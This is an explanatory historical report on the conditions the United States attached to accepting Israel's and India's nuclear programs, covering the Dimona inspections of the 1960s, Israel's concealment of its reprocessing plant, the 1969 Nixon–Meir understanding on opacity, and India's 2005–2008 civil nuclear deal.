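# Conditions attached to accepting Israel's and India's nuclear programs, and how well they were kept

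## The two nuclear bargains and what each side promised

Israel and India both have nuclear weapons, and neither has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that recognizes only five nuclear-weapon states. The United States opposed both programs for years before accepting them. It accepted Israel's in 1969, through a secret understanding between President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir, and India's publicly, through a deal negotiated from 2005 to 2008. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that India had about 190 warheads and Israel about 90 in January 2026.

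Accommodation is a great power's decision to live with another state's nuclear program instead of trying to end it. For both Israel and India, it came with conditions, meaning things the accepted state promised, or that Washington asked it to promise, in return. Whether such promises hold once the great power stops objecting also matters outside nuclear policy, since governments may have to settle terms with states or companies that reach frontier AI after the leaders.

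### How a reactor makes bomb material

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, fissile materials that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium can't, because only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. One route to a bomb is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 to 2–5 percent for most power reactors and typically above 90 percent for weapons. The other route is plutonium, which hardly exists in nature but is produced in reactors.

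When a uranium-235 nucleus splits inside a reactor, it releases a few neutrons. One splits another nucleus and keeps the reaction going, while some of the others hit uranium-238 nuclei. A uranium-238 nucleus that absorbs a neutron becomes uranium-239, which decays into neptunium-239 and then plutonium-239 within a few days, as the French physics institute IN2P3 explains in *Transforming a fertile nucleus into a fissile nucleus*.

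This happens in any reactor with uranium-238 in its fuel, whatever the owner intends. In a study of how to dispose of surplus weapons plutonium, the US National Academies calculated that a large light-water reactor, the common type of power reactor, discharges about 300 kilograms of plutonium a year in its spent fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites worldwide, assumes that eight kilograms is enough for a first-generation bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021). By these figures, one reactor discharges enough plutonium each year for more than 35 bombs.

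Nobody can use that plutonium until it is separated from the fuel, and its quality depends on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor. Plutonium from fuel removed early is almost pure plutonium-239. The longer the fuel stays in, the more plutonium-240 builds up, which splits spontaneously and can start the chain reaction too soon, so that the bomb "fizzles" and explodes with less force. Weapons-grade plutonium has about 6 percent plutonium-240, while plutonium from power reactors typically has around 25 percent. The National Academies nevertheless concluded that virtually any mixture of plutonium isotopes can be used in a bomb, and estimated that even a fizzle of the first American test device would have yielded about one kiloton, the force of a thousand tons of TNT.

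Reprocessing extracts plutonium from spent fuel. Workers chop up the fuel, dissolve it in acid and separate the elements chemically, behind heavy shielding because the fuel is intensely radioactive. The chemistry is the same whether the plutonium goes back into a power reactor or into a warhead. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, India obtained a reprocessing plant under the cover of a civilian program for breeder reactors, which are meant to produce more fissile fuel than they consume, and used the plant for its weapons.

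A state that wants only bombs can build something simpler than a power station. A reactor that makes no electricity can run cooler, which makes it cheaper, and if it uses heavy water or graphite to slow its neutrons, it can burn natural uranium without enrichment. But a power reactor can also make plutonium for bombs if its operators remove the fuel early, and some heavy-water designs let them change fuel without shutting down. An inspector can therefore tell very little about how a reactor is being used by looking at it from outside, and has to know how long the fuel stayed in and where it went next.

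### The NPT and two kinds of safeguards

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China qualify. They promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help anyone else get them, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. In return, the treaty affirms these members' right to nuclear energy and to "the fullest possible exchange" of civilian equipment and know-how.

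Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cutoff, Israel and India would have to give up their nuclear weapons to join. India first exploded a device in 1974. Israel had one by 1967, according to *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), a National Security Archive collection of declassified American papers, but Israel has never acknowledged exploding one.

Safeguards are the accounting, cameras, seals and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Under comprehensive safeguards, the standard arrangement for NPT members without nuclear weapons, the agency has "the right and obligation" to see that safeguards cover all nuclear material in the state. By May 2023 it had concluded such agreements with 182 states, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*. Any of these states would breach its agreement merely by keeping a hidden stock of plutonium.

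India, Israel and Pakistan have what the IAEA calls item-specific safeguards, which cover only the material, facilities and other items named in each agreement. If a reactor is not on the list, its plutonium can go into warheads without breaking the agreement. The IAEA's conclusion for 2024 on these three countries likewise concerned only the items under safeguards.

A state can add an Additional Protocol to its safeguards agreement. The model version of the protocol gives inspectors more information and wider access. States with comprehensive safeguards that sign one must accept every provision of the model. The IAEA explains that states with facility-specific agreements may choose which measures to accept, so two countries with Additional Protocols can have quite different obligations to inspectors.

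### Israel, from Dimona to 1969

Israel's program grew out of secret agreements with France and Norway in the late 1950s, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies. Construction near Dimona, in the Negev desert, began in 1958. American diplomats first heard about the project in the summer of 1960 from an American corporate official in Tel Aviv, the National Security Archive (2015) reported. CNN's *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program* (2026) recounts that when an American passenger in an Israeli helicopter asked about the building site that year, the group's Finance Ministry escort made up on the spot that it was a "textile factory".

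In December 1960, an American intelligence committee reported that Dimona would include a reprocessing plant and was related to weapons. The historians Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, know of no other American report that stated this so plainly. Until the late 1960s, later assessments treated reprocessing as an open question. This question mattered most because a state cannot get usable plutonium from a reactor without a reprocessing plant.

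American teams visited Dimona during the 1960s. From 1965 Israel also repeated its non-introduction pledge, that it would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968 the United States and Israel completed the terms for a sale of F-4 Phantom jets. The following spring, Nixon's officials, who now thought Israel had the bomb or was about to have it, began a secret review of how to respond. They agreed that Israel should sign the NPT and stop its weapons work. *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969* (Burr and Cohen, 2014) uses declassified papers to show that they disagreed on how hard to push, and in particular on whether to hold back the Phantoms. Nixon refused to use the jets as leverage.

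Nixon met Meir alone on 26 September 1969. Burr and Cohen have found no record in either country's archives of what the two agreed. Later documents suggest that Meir promised restraint, which the National Security Archive summarizes as "no test, no declaration, no visibility", and that the White House stopped pressing Israel over its nuclear program in return. In February 1970 Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that Israel had no intention of signing the NPT. The White House then ended the visits to Dimona.

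The outcome was nuclear opacity, Israel's policy of neither confirming nor denying that it has the bomb. In his introduction to a National Security Archive collection on the subject, Avner Cohen calls it in practice a joint policy of Israel and the United States. According to CNN, the policy was still in force in November 2026, although some Democrats in Congress wanted Washington to drop it.

### India, from the 1974 test to 2008

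India called the device it exploded in 1974 "peaceful". The United States responded by setting up the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), in which exporting states coordinate their rules, and a few years later halted its own nuclear exports to India and pressed other suppliers to do the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. In 1998 India tested nuclear devices again, this time openly as weapons.

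Seven years later Washington reversed course. On 18 July 2005, as Bush and Singh (2005), in *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh*, announced, India would take on the "same responsibilities and practices" as other leading nuclear countries and acquire the same benefits. Singh's commitments were these:

1. Identify and separate civilian and military nuclear facilities and programs "in a phased manner", and file a declaration of the civilian ones with the IAEA.
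2. Decide to place the civilian facilities "voluntarily" under IAEA safeguards.
3. Sign and adhere to an Additional Protocol for the civilian facilities.
4. Continue India's unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing.
5. Work with the United States towards a multilateral Fissile Material Cut-Off Treaty, which would end production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons.
6. Refrain from transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology to states that lack it, and support international efforts to limit its spread.
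7. Secure nuclear materials and technology through comprehensive export-control laws, and follow the guidelines of the NSG and of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a similar group for missile exports.

Singh did not promise to join the NPT, cap India's arsenal or stop making bomb material in the meantime. Bush promised to ask Congress to change American law and to "work with friends and allies to adjust international regimes" so that India could buy nuclear fuel and reactors.

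American law was a considerable obstacle to civilian nuclear trade with India. Any significant trade of this kind requires a "123 agreement", named after section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2025) explains that such an agreement must normally guarantee comprehensive safeguards if the partner is a non-nuclear-weapon state. India had the bomb but counted as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and it would not open its weapons sites to inspectors.

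The Hyde Act, which Bush signed on 18 December 2006, let the president waive several of the usual requirements for India. By then India had drawn up a Separation Plan listing the sites it would call civilian. Negotiators announced an agreed text of the 123 agreement on 27 July 2007. The IAEA's board approved India's safeguards agreement on 1 August 2008, and in September the NSG, at Washington's urging, exempted India from some of its export guidelines. Bush sent the 123 agreement to Congress on 10 September. Congress waived its review period and approved the agreement by 298 votes to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate. The two governments signed it on 10 October, and it entered into force on 6 December.

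France had already signed a nuclear agreement with India on 30 September. The Congressional Research Service observed that after the NSG waiver, decisions about nuclear trade with India were almost entirely up to individual governments.

India's promises are spread over several documents with different legal force. The joint statement is a political declaration. The Hyde Act binds American officials but not India. India has a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and a 123 agreement with the United States. Israel's bargain has no comparable set of documents.

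| | Israel, 1969 | India, 2005–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| The accepted state gave | The non-introduction pledge and a promise of restraint | The seven commitments of July 2005, and a letter stating its intention to seek American reactors with at least 10,000 megawatts of capacity |
| The accepted state got | Relief from pressure to sign the NPT, an end to visits to Dimona, and its Phantom jets | Access to foreign fuel and reactors while its weapons sites stayed closed to inspectors |
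| The United States gave | Its demand for an NPT signature, its access to Dimona, and its own silence about the bomb | An exemption from its own law, diplomatic work to win the NSG waiver, and consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel in a new, safeguarded plant |
| The United States got | A program out of public view, which made it easier to keep opposing the bomb elsewhere | Inspectors at India's civilian sites, promises on testing and exports, and a closer partnership |
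| Form | A private conversation with no known record | Public statements, statutes and written agreements |

### Four questions for every condition

How clear was the wording? Two governments that read a sentence differently can disagree about whether anyone has broken it.

Some breaches are easier to detect than others. A nuclear explosion is much harder to hide than a few kilograms of plutonium, and under facility-specific safeguards, inspectors cannot see what happens at unlisted sites.

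Evidence that a condition was broken may go unused if nobody has the job of looking for it, or if the government responsible for looking would prefer not to find it.

The consequences of a breach may differ between paper and practice. Under the Atomic Energy Act, for instance, the United States must stop nuclear exports to a non-nuclear-weapon state that explodes a nuclear device. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the president can waive the cutoff by determining that it would seriously harm American nonproliferation aims or otherwise endanger national security, and the waiver stands unless Congress adopts a joint resolution against it.

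## American inspections of Israel's Dimona reactor, 1961–1969

Before it accepted Israel's nuclear program, the United States asked Israel to keep the Dimona reactor peaceful and to let Americans verify this. Israel readily promised that it was peaceful. In December 1960, Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion called it a research reactor that would serve "agriculture, health and science", according to JTA's *Ben Gurion Reports on New Atomic Reactor Stresses Peaceful Purposes*.

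President John F. Kennedy made a visit a condition of normal relations, and Israel put him off for weeks. On 20 May 1961, two scientists from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran America's nuclear program, toured the unfinished site. They were "satisfied that nothing was concealed from them", as Cohen and Burr recount in *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem*. Their hosts mentioned that the reactor's power might later double, which would have meant much more plutonium, but the visitors attributed this to cautious design. Ten days later, according to the Israeli transcript, Ben-Gurion told Kennedy that "for the time being" the reactor's only purposes were peaceful. American intelligence analysts were unconvinced, and concluded that October that Israel was, at a minimum, preparing so that it could make weapons promptly if it decided to.

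The second visit lasted about 40 minutes. In September 1962 two AEC scientists were in Israel to inspect a small American-supplied reactor at Soreq. Their host, the physicist Yuval Ne'eman, was bringing them back from the Dead Sea when he suggested dropping in on Dimona's director. They didn't enter every building, and they weren't sure whether they were guests or inspectors. A State Department memo written that December records all of this. The evidence that Israel planned the detour is Ne'eman's account, given to Cohen in the 1990s. He called it a "trick" and recalled that when the Americans kept asking for a visit, he told them "you just did it". Within weeks of the detour, the State Department was assuring Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, that the visit had confirmed Israel's statements.

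### Kennedy's letters of 1963

In April 1963 Kennedy asked for two visits a year, with full access to the site. The National Security Archive (2019) gives the technical reason for this interval, based on State Department papers. A research reactor would discharge its fuel about every two years, but one making as much weapons-grade plutonium as possible would do so about every six months. If Americans came only once a year, Israel could run a full load of fuel through the reactor and remove it between visits.

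Ben-Gurion replied with long letters about the Arab threat and Israel's need for security guarantees. Kennedy answered that America's "commitment to and support of Israel" could be "seriously jeopardized" if Washington could not get "reliable information" about Dimona. Ben-Gurion resigned in June, before the American ambassador, Walworth Barbour, could deliver Kennedy's last letter to him. In July Barbour gave almost the same text to the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol. Kennedy wanted a visit to Dimona that summer, another in June 1964, and one every six months after that. The demand was unusual because the United States had not helped build Dimona and Israel had broken no law or agreement, as the National Security Archive's *The Kennedy/Ben Gurion/Eshkol Nuclear Exchange* points out.

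Eshkol took about seven weeks to reply. On 19 August he agreed to a visit in late 1963, before the reactor started up, and said he was confident the two sides could settle a schedule later. He did not agree to two visits a year. George Ball, a senior State Department official, noticed the omission and suggested that Kennedy reply as if Eshkol had agreed. Kennedy did so, without mentioning the difference. By November 1964 Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, was reminding Eshkol of "the semi-annual visits on which we have previously agreed".

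Israel didn't keep its promise of a visit before start-up either. When Americans next came, in January 1964, the Israelis told them the reactor had begun a sustained chain reaction on 26 December. The Hebrew website of Israel's atomic energy commission dates the start of operations to July 1963. If that is correct, the reactor was already running when Eshkol made the promise.

### What the inspectors saw

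The National Security Archive counts six annual inspections from 1964 to 1969, and two earlier visits bring the total to eight. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020), which reprints an essay by Burr and Cohen, counts nine teams.

| Date | Time at Dimona | What the visitors concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May 1961 | A guided tour | Peaceful, with nothing concealed |
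| 26 September 1962 | About 40 minutes | A research reactor |
| 18 January 1964 | About 11 hours | Israel's present intention was research |
| 30 January 1965 | About 10½ hours | No near-term possibility of a weapons program |
| 2 April 1966 | Just under 11 hours | No evidence of weapons work |
| April 1967 | – | No evidence of weapons work or of plans for it |
| 1968 | – | – |
| July 1969 | Restricted by Israel | No "full examination" was possible |

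Israel largely controlled the timing. The visits of 1961, 1964, 1965 and 1966 all fell on a Saturday, the Jewish sabbath. In late 1964 Eshkol asked to put off the next visit until after Israel's elections in November 1965. American agencies calculated that two years without a visit would give Israel time to make 6 to 12 kilograms of plutonium, enough for one or two test devices. Johnson insisted on an earlier date, and Eshkol offered 30 January 1965.

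The State Department then asked for two full days on site, access to operating records, and permission to take independent measurements and trace any plutonium the reactor had made. Eshkol refused. He said the Americans must be "invited guests of Israel" and not inspectors. The team also asked to start on the Friday afternoon, but its hosts said this would mean telling many more people why the Americans were there.

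Brown (1965), the AEC official who sent the team's report to Congress, acknowledged that the three men could not see every facility in one day. They had to cut technical discussions short to get around the site, and no American team had yet examined the workshop area. When the team asked about uranium bought abroad, the Israelis ruled the question "outside the scope of this visit". The team still thought it had seen enough to judge, and reported that Dimona had no plant for separating plutonium, though Israel could build a small one inside an existing building within perhaps two years.

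The same report describes a center in decline. The fuel plant was on standby, nobody had approved a research budget, and the director, Manes Pratt, talked about shutting down the reactor. Burr and Cohen suspect that Israel may have staged some of this.

In 1966 the inspectors looked for signs of reprocessing, such as missing fuel, radioactive waste and laboratories equipped to support a separation plant. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1966) accounts for about 41 tonnes of uranium, partly from Israeli records and partly by counting. The waste tanks were unused. According to the records, the reactor had run at less than 8 percent of capacity over the previous year. The team saw only a "bare possibility" that Israel had made about three kilograms of plutonium since the last visit, less than half what the IAEA assumes a first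 bomb requires.

The inspectors considered whether Israel had deceived them and thought it unlikely, but they saw how it could be done. Israel had bought 80 to 100 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Argentina, and everyone at Dimona claimed to know nothing about it. If Israel ran that uranium through the reactor between visits and showed them records of low use, the inspectors would not find out.

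By then, Israel had finished its separation plant and was starting to produce weapons-grade plutonium, according to *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025). In February 1967, Washington learned that two Israeli sources had indicated that Israel "could be much closer to nuclear weapons capability than we had supposed", as Barbour put it in a cable quoted in *Of Centrifuges and Subterfuges* (Cohen, 2025). The State Department's intelligence bureau wanted the next inspectors to look into the claims, but it is unclear what the inspectors were told. In April the team unanimously found "no discernible evidence" that Israel intended to separate plutonium for weapons, according to the *Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1967). About a month later, as war approached, Israel assembled its first two or three nuclear devices, using plutonium from Dimona.

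### How Israel hid the plant

The underground plant was six stories deep. The French company Saint-Gobain supplied it under a contract separate from the official French–Israeli agreement, and very few people in either country knew about it.

Pratt told the 1961 visitors that Dimona would prepare Israel for nuclear power, and Israeli hosts kept to this cover story afterwards. Cohen and Burr write that staff spent weeks before each visit making the site fit the story. Pratt told the 1965 team that the spent fuel would probably go back to France for processing. Israel never sent it back and instead reprocessed the reactor core every six months, the interval that had worried the State Department in 1963.

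Some of this is known from documents of the time, such as the Israeli record of a ministerial consultation on 6 September 1963, in which Eshkol worried that the Americans might discover the plant. Much of the rest came out later. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, who had worked at Dimona, described the site to London's *Sunday Times*, and Francis Perrin, a former head of France's atomic energy commission, confirmed that France had helped build the plant. French sources put its completion at around 1965. The account of Israel assembling devices in 1967 comes from a participant's testimony, published 50 years later.

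### The lost finding of 1960

The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee correctly identified the plant in a report issued on 2 December 1960, before any inspector had visited Dimona. The report did not explain how the committee knew.

The finding disappeared within a week. A CIA estimate of 8 December allowed for "a number of interpretations" of the site, as did the Atomic Energy Commission (1960), which listed research, plutonium production and electricity as possible purposes. The design had included a separation plant from the start, but from 1961 analysts assumed that Israel would have to take a new political decision to build one, and that American intelligence would probably notice if it did. Each inspection team that failed to find a plant therefore seemed to confirm that Israel had not yet decided to make weapons.

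Nobody has established why later analysts dropped the finding. Cohen and Burr call it a mystery and suggest that the few people who knew may have guarded the information too closely. Something similar had happened before. According to the National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed*, a January 1961 CIA review found that parts of the intelligence community had held information since April 1958 that could have alerted them to Israel's intentions. Other analysts may instead have distrusted the claim because it came without a source.

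John Hadden, the CIA's station chief in Israel from 1964 to 1968, led Cohen to understand that his office knew about the reprocessing and was not allowed any contact with the visiting scientists. If so, the CIA withheld what it knew from the inspectors. Hadden's account is hard to reconcile with the available intelligence estimates, which continued to treat the reprocessing plant as unbuilt. In July 1963 the CIA's director had told Kennedy that the first inspection should reveal much about Israel's intentions, including whether it was building one. Hadden's office may have learned more later, but no declassified document yet confirms his account.

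### Deception and reluctance

Israeli deception is enough to explain why the inspectors got it wrong. They knew what to look for, but what they found matched their hosts' account. Deception doesn't explain why Washington relied on visits that its own specialists considered inadequate. In 1963 Algie Wells of the AEC warned that, without access to internal records, visits "would not provide assurance" that Israel was not using the reactor's materials for military purposes. The 1964 inspection team wrote that even a more intrusive inspection would not prove that Dimona was purely peaceful.

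Robert Webber, the science attaché at the American embassy, told State Department officials in November 1965 that Dimona made "no sense except as the basis for a [future] weapons project", and that inspectors needed to come more often and see better records of the uranium. He had seen "no sign" of a separation plant at Dimona but believed that Israel was working on one somewhere.

American officials had reasons to settle for less. Rodger Davies of the State Department argued in 1964 that cutting off aid would give Washington little leverage over Israel, which could "survive and flourish" without it. Johnson also wanted to be able to tell Nasser that Dimona was peaceful, so that Egypt would not attack it or seek a bomb of its own. The 1965 inspectors were told before they left that one purpose of their trip was to reassure the Arabs. A finding that Israel was making weapons would have made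 that reassurance impossible.

Still, Kennedy risked a crisis to get the visits, and Johnson refused to let two years pass without one. The evidence fits a combination of the two explanations, since Israel deceived the inspectors and Washington sent them on terms that made them easy to deceive. Neither president carried out Kennedy's threat to reconsider American support. Johnson's government went ahead with the Phantom sale in 1968, although Israel had never allowed two visits a year.

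The evidence of American reluctance is strongest for 1969, when many American officials already believed that Israel had the bomb or soon would. Israel restricted that July's visit so tightly that Barbour asked Prime Minister Meir for another, without success. According to the National Security Archive, AEC participants partly blamed their own government, which they said was "not prepared to support a real 'inspection' effort" in which they could ask direct questions.

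No visits took place after Nixon's private meeting with Meir in September 1969. The White House had ended them without telling the lower-level officials who dealt with Dimona, and in June 1970 Robert Munn, on the State Department's Israel desk, was still trying to schedule the next one. The Americans had gone to Dimona as guests, whereas inspectors in India work under a written agreement with the IAEA. No treaty required Israel to let anyone replace the Americans. As of 2015 the IAEA had never monitored the site, according to the National Security Archive.

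## The 1969 US–Israeli understanding and Israel's promise of silence

While American teams were still visiting Dimona, Washington also relied on Israel's pledge not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. The two governments had never agreed on what "introduce" meant.

### Two readings of "introduce"

The disagreement came into the open in November 1968, during the last talks on the sale of Phantom jets. Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, tried and failed to make the sale conditional on Israel signing the NPT. He also asked what the pledge ruled out. Ambassador Rabin said that in his "personal" view, a country introduced nuclear weapons by testing one or by officially acknowledging that it had them. Warnke thought that possessing all the physical components of a weapon was enough to count as introducing it (Burr and Cohen 2014).

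Israel had already broken its pledge by Warnke's definition if it assembled its first devices in 1967, as an Israeli participant later testified. Under Rabin's definition, Israel could build an entire arsenal without breaking the pledge, as long as it did not test the weapons or admit to having them.

Warnke told Rabin that the United States had learned "facts" about the Israeli program that came as a "surprise and shock". Rabin asked what they were, but Warnke's reply is still classified. President Johnson told Warnke to stop pressing Rabin on the definition, and in the letters that completed the sale, each government reserved its own interpretation. Years later, Warnke told Cohen that Rabin's interpretation had made him realize Israel already had the bomb.

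### The policy review of 1969

Nixon took office in January 1969 with little enthusiasm for the NPT. On 5 February he decided to ratify it but barred officials from planning to press other countries to join, according to the National Security Archive. Morton Halperin, who worked for Kissinger on the National Security Council staff, remembered Kissinger's view that countries facing serious threats would naturally seek nuclear weapons, and that Washington should stay out of their way.

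The Pentagon disagreed. On 15 February, Warnke, who stayed on briefly under Nixon, wrote to the new defense secretary, Melvin Laird, urging "another serious, concerted, and sustained effort" to stop Israel's work on nuclear weapons and missiles. Laird agreed and pressed the point with Kissinger and the State Department.

Joseph Sisco, who handled the Middle East at the State Department, suspected that Israel was following a "last wire" approach, with every component ready and only final assembly and testing left. He was as worried as Laird but doubted that the United States could do much. He wrote that withholding American arms would be "futile and probably counterproductive" and that a real showdown would set off an extraordinary political fight at home.

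On 11 April Kissinger ordered a formal study, National Security Study Memorandum 40 (NSSM 40), which was so sensitive that even its title was still secret in 2006. He left out the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the Dimona visits, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which normally dealt with proliferation. Burr and Cohen suggest that he may have feared the arms control agency's director would side with Laird.

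In their reports of 30 May, the agencies all wanted Israel to sign the NPT and promise not to produce nuclear weapons. The State Department preferred to try persuasion first and raise arms supplies only if Israel was unresponsive, while the Pentagon wanted to push hard from the start.

David Packard, Laird's deputy, proposed a softer approach at a meeting of senior officials on 26 June. If Israel signed the treaty and promised not to deploy nuclear weapons, he said, "we could live with a secret research and development program". This was hard to reconcile with the treaty, but nobody seems to have pointed that out. The CIA's representative told the meeting that Israel had 11 missiles and would have 25 to 30 by the end of 1970, ten of them reportedly with nuclear warheads.

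An options paper drafted for Nixon soon afterwards called it "unrealistic" to make Israel give up its weapons program. The stated aim would instead be to stop Israel "from assembling completed explosive devices". This was already less than Warnke had wanted, because Israel could keep the parts.

Officials still had to decide whether to threaten to withhold the Phantom jets. Packard favored pressure, and on 14 July he warned Laird that failing to apply it "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel". Two days later Kissinger told Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, that Nixon was "leery" of using the jets as pressure. Burr and Cohen judge that Nixon's decision not to do so left the United States with no leverage.

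It is unclear exactly why Nixon overruled his officials, but a memo that Kissinger drafted around 19 July gives a clue. Kissinger still thought Washington might be able to use the jets to win some concessions, but he also wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". If that was right, Washington could get much of what it wanted as long as Israel's bomb stayed secret, and Israel was already keeping it secret.

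### Three questions for Rabin

Richardson and Packard summoned Rabin on 29 July. Richardson called an Israeli bomb a "direct threat to United States national security" and asked about three things:

1. Where did Israel stand on signing the NPT?
2. Would it confirm that "non-introduction" meant not possessing nuclear weapons?
3. Would it promise not to produce or deploy its Jericho missile for three years?

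Rabin answered none of them. He said the treaty was "under study" and reminded the Americans that the Dimona visits gave them a closer look at Israel's nuclear work than they got at any other ally's. Richardson replied that the visits did not remove Washington's concerns. The Americans did refuse one Israeli request, to move the first Phantom deliveries up a month to August. When Richardson asked again in late August, Rabin said the subject was difficult for his government so close to an election. Meir would take it up with Nixon in September.

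In a paper prepared for Meir's visit, the State Department warned that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb", and American intelligence had evidence that several missile launch sites were complete. The department still advised Nixon to ask Meir for all three assurances.

### The meeting of 26 September 1969

Nixon and Meir met alone in the Oval Office. No record of their conversation is known, and historians have reconstructed its terms from later papers. Nixon told Ambassador Barbour that he had dictated an account. When Barbour and Sisco tried to get it, Kissinger wrote "have never seen" on a staff memo about their request. Meir later said of Nixon only, "I could not quote him then, and I will not quote him now." Rabin wrote in his memoirs that the understandings were informal and that nobody recorded them.

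The best evidence of the understanding is a series of memos that Kissinger sent Nixon in October and November. Kissinger had not attended Nixon's meeting with Meir, but he was writing to Nixon, who had. He noted that Nixon had told Meir his main concern was that Israel make "no visible introduction of nuclear weapons" and undertake no test program. This was essentially Rabin's definition of "introduction" from November 1968, which US officials had spent the summer trying to replace.

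It is less certain whether Meir told Nixon that Israel had the bomb. Cohen and Burr (2006), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, think she probably did, openly or tacitly, since she had believed for years that Israel should tell the Americans the truth. In 1992 Nixon told the interviewer Larry King that he knew for certain Israel had the bomb, but wouldn't reveal his source.

Rabin gave Kissinger his answers in early October. Asked whether Israel would promise not to possess nuclear weapons, he replied that it would "not become a nuclear power". Kissinger wondered how a country could become a nuclear power without possessing nuclear weapons, and Rabin said only that the Israelis "prefer" their wording. Rabin also said that Israel would not deploy strategic missiles until at least 1972 and that its next government would consider the NPT.

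On 15 October Rabin formally told Richardson that "introduction" meant the transformation of a non-nuclear-weapon country into a nuclear-weapon country. Kissinger advised Nixon that this resembled the NPT's distinction, so Washington could say it had Israel's assurance of remaining a non-nuclear-weapon state. But the resemblance weakened the promise, because under the treaty's 1967 cutoff Israel could build any number of bombs and still not count as a nuclear-weapon state. Kissinger argued that Israel would be accepting the treaty's main obligation, not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, but Rabin had refused to promise anything about possession.

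Kissinger valued the wording partly for the record it would leave. He wrote that it would give the administration a "rationale for standing down" and so end the internal argument about pressing Israel.

Nixon approved a message asking Meir to make "a vigorous personal effort" to win her cabinet's approval of the NPT. In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel would not sign. He asked for an assurance that Washington would never link the treaty to arms sales, but Kissinger was noncommittal.

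| | What American officials sought in summer 1969 | What Washington accepted |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | Signature and ratification by the end of the year | No signature |
| Nuclear weapons | A private promise not to possess them | A promise not to become "a nuclear power", with no test, no declaration and no visible weapons |
| Missiles | No production or deployment of the Jericho for three years | No deployment until at least 1972 |

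The missile promise had an end date, and Israel now has up to 50 Jericho missiles, according to a recent American estimate. The lasting conditions were that Israel would neither test a nuclear weapon nor admit to having one. Whether it kept the promise not to test depends largely on what caused a flash over the South Atlantic in 1979.

### How the promise came to bind Washington

Israel's silence would have been of little use if American officials had publicly confirmed that it had the bomb. They soon had the intelligence to do so, as a 1974 estimate by the whole American intelligence community concluded that Israel "already has produced nuclear weapons".

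By 1975, Israel's promise of public silence had come to limit what the State Department would tell Congress in private. When a congressman asked that year what the department knew about Israel's nuclear program, officials debated whether to be as explicit as the CIA and chose a much vaguer answer, even though it would be classified. They feared that a clear statement, if leaked, "would have the effect of fact" and do serious political damage in the Middle East and among American allies.

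Cohen and Burr call the result a "don't ask, don't tell" arrangement, in which Washington also gave Israel some political cover at international meetings on the NPT. Later presidents may have renewed this private understanding between two leaders, making it close to a standing commitment. According to Beyond Nuclear International's *A new report from ICAN looks at the reality and implications* (2024), every president since Bill Clinton has reportedly signed a letter saying that arms control efforts would not target Israel.

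American law gave Washington another reason to stay quiet. The Symington Amendment of 1976 bars aid to countries that trade in uranium enrichment equipment or technology outside international safeguards. DeCamp (2026), in *Rubio: 'Most of the World Assesses' That Israel Has Nuclear Weapons*, writes that ambiguity has let presidents send Israel military aid without worrying about this law. An admission would raise the question of whether the ban applies, but it isn't obvious that an admission alone would trigger it, since the amendment as DeCamp describes it concerns enrichment and Israel's known route to the bomb was plutonium.

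It would also reopen a case from the mid-1960s, when American nuclear officials realized that a Pennsylvania plant was missing hundreds of pounds of weapons-grade uranium. CNN reported that some intelligence officials believed the uranium had gone to Israel.

The understanding had no known penalty for breaking the silence. Washington could presumably have resumed pressing Israel over its weapons. But the longer American officials avoided saying what they knew, the more embarrassing it would have been to expose Israel.

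### Leaks and slips since 1973

Israel kept quiet even at the worst moments of the 1973 war, which began with a surprise attack by Egypt and Syria. In 2006, Cohen and Burr found it "striking" how faithfully governments of the left and the right had kept the secret.

The biggest disclosure came in 1986, when Mordechai Vanunu described Dimona to the *Sunday Times* and gave it photographs of weapon components. Israel jailed him for treason and released him in 2004. After his disclosure, the public could learn about the bomb from the press, but neither Israel nor the United States had to change its official position.

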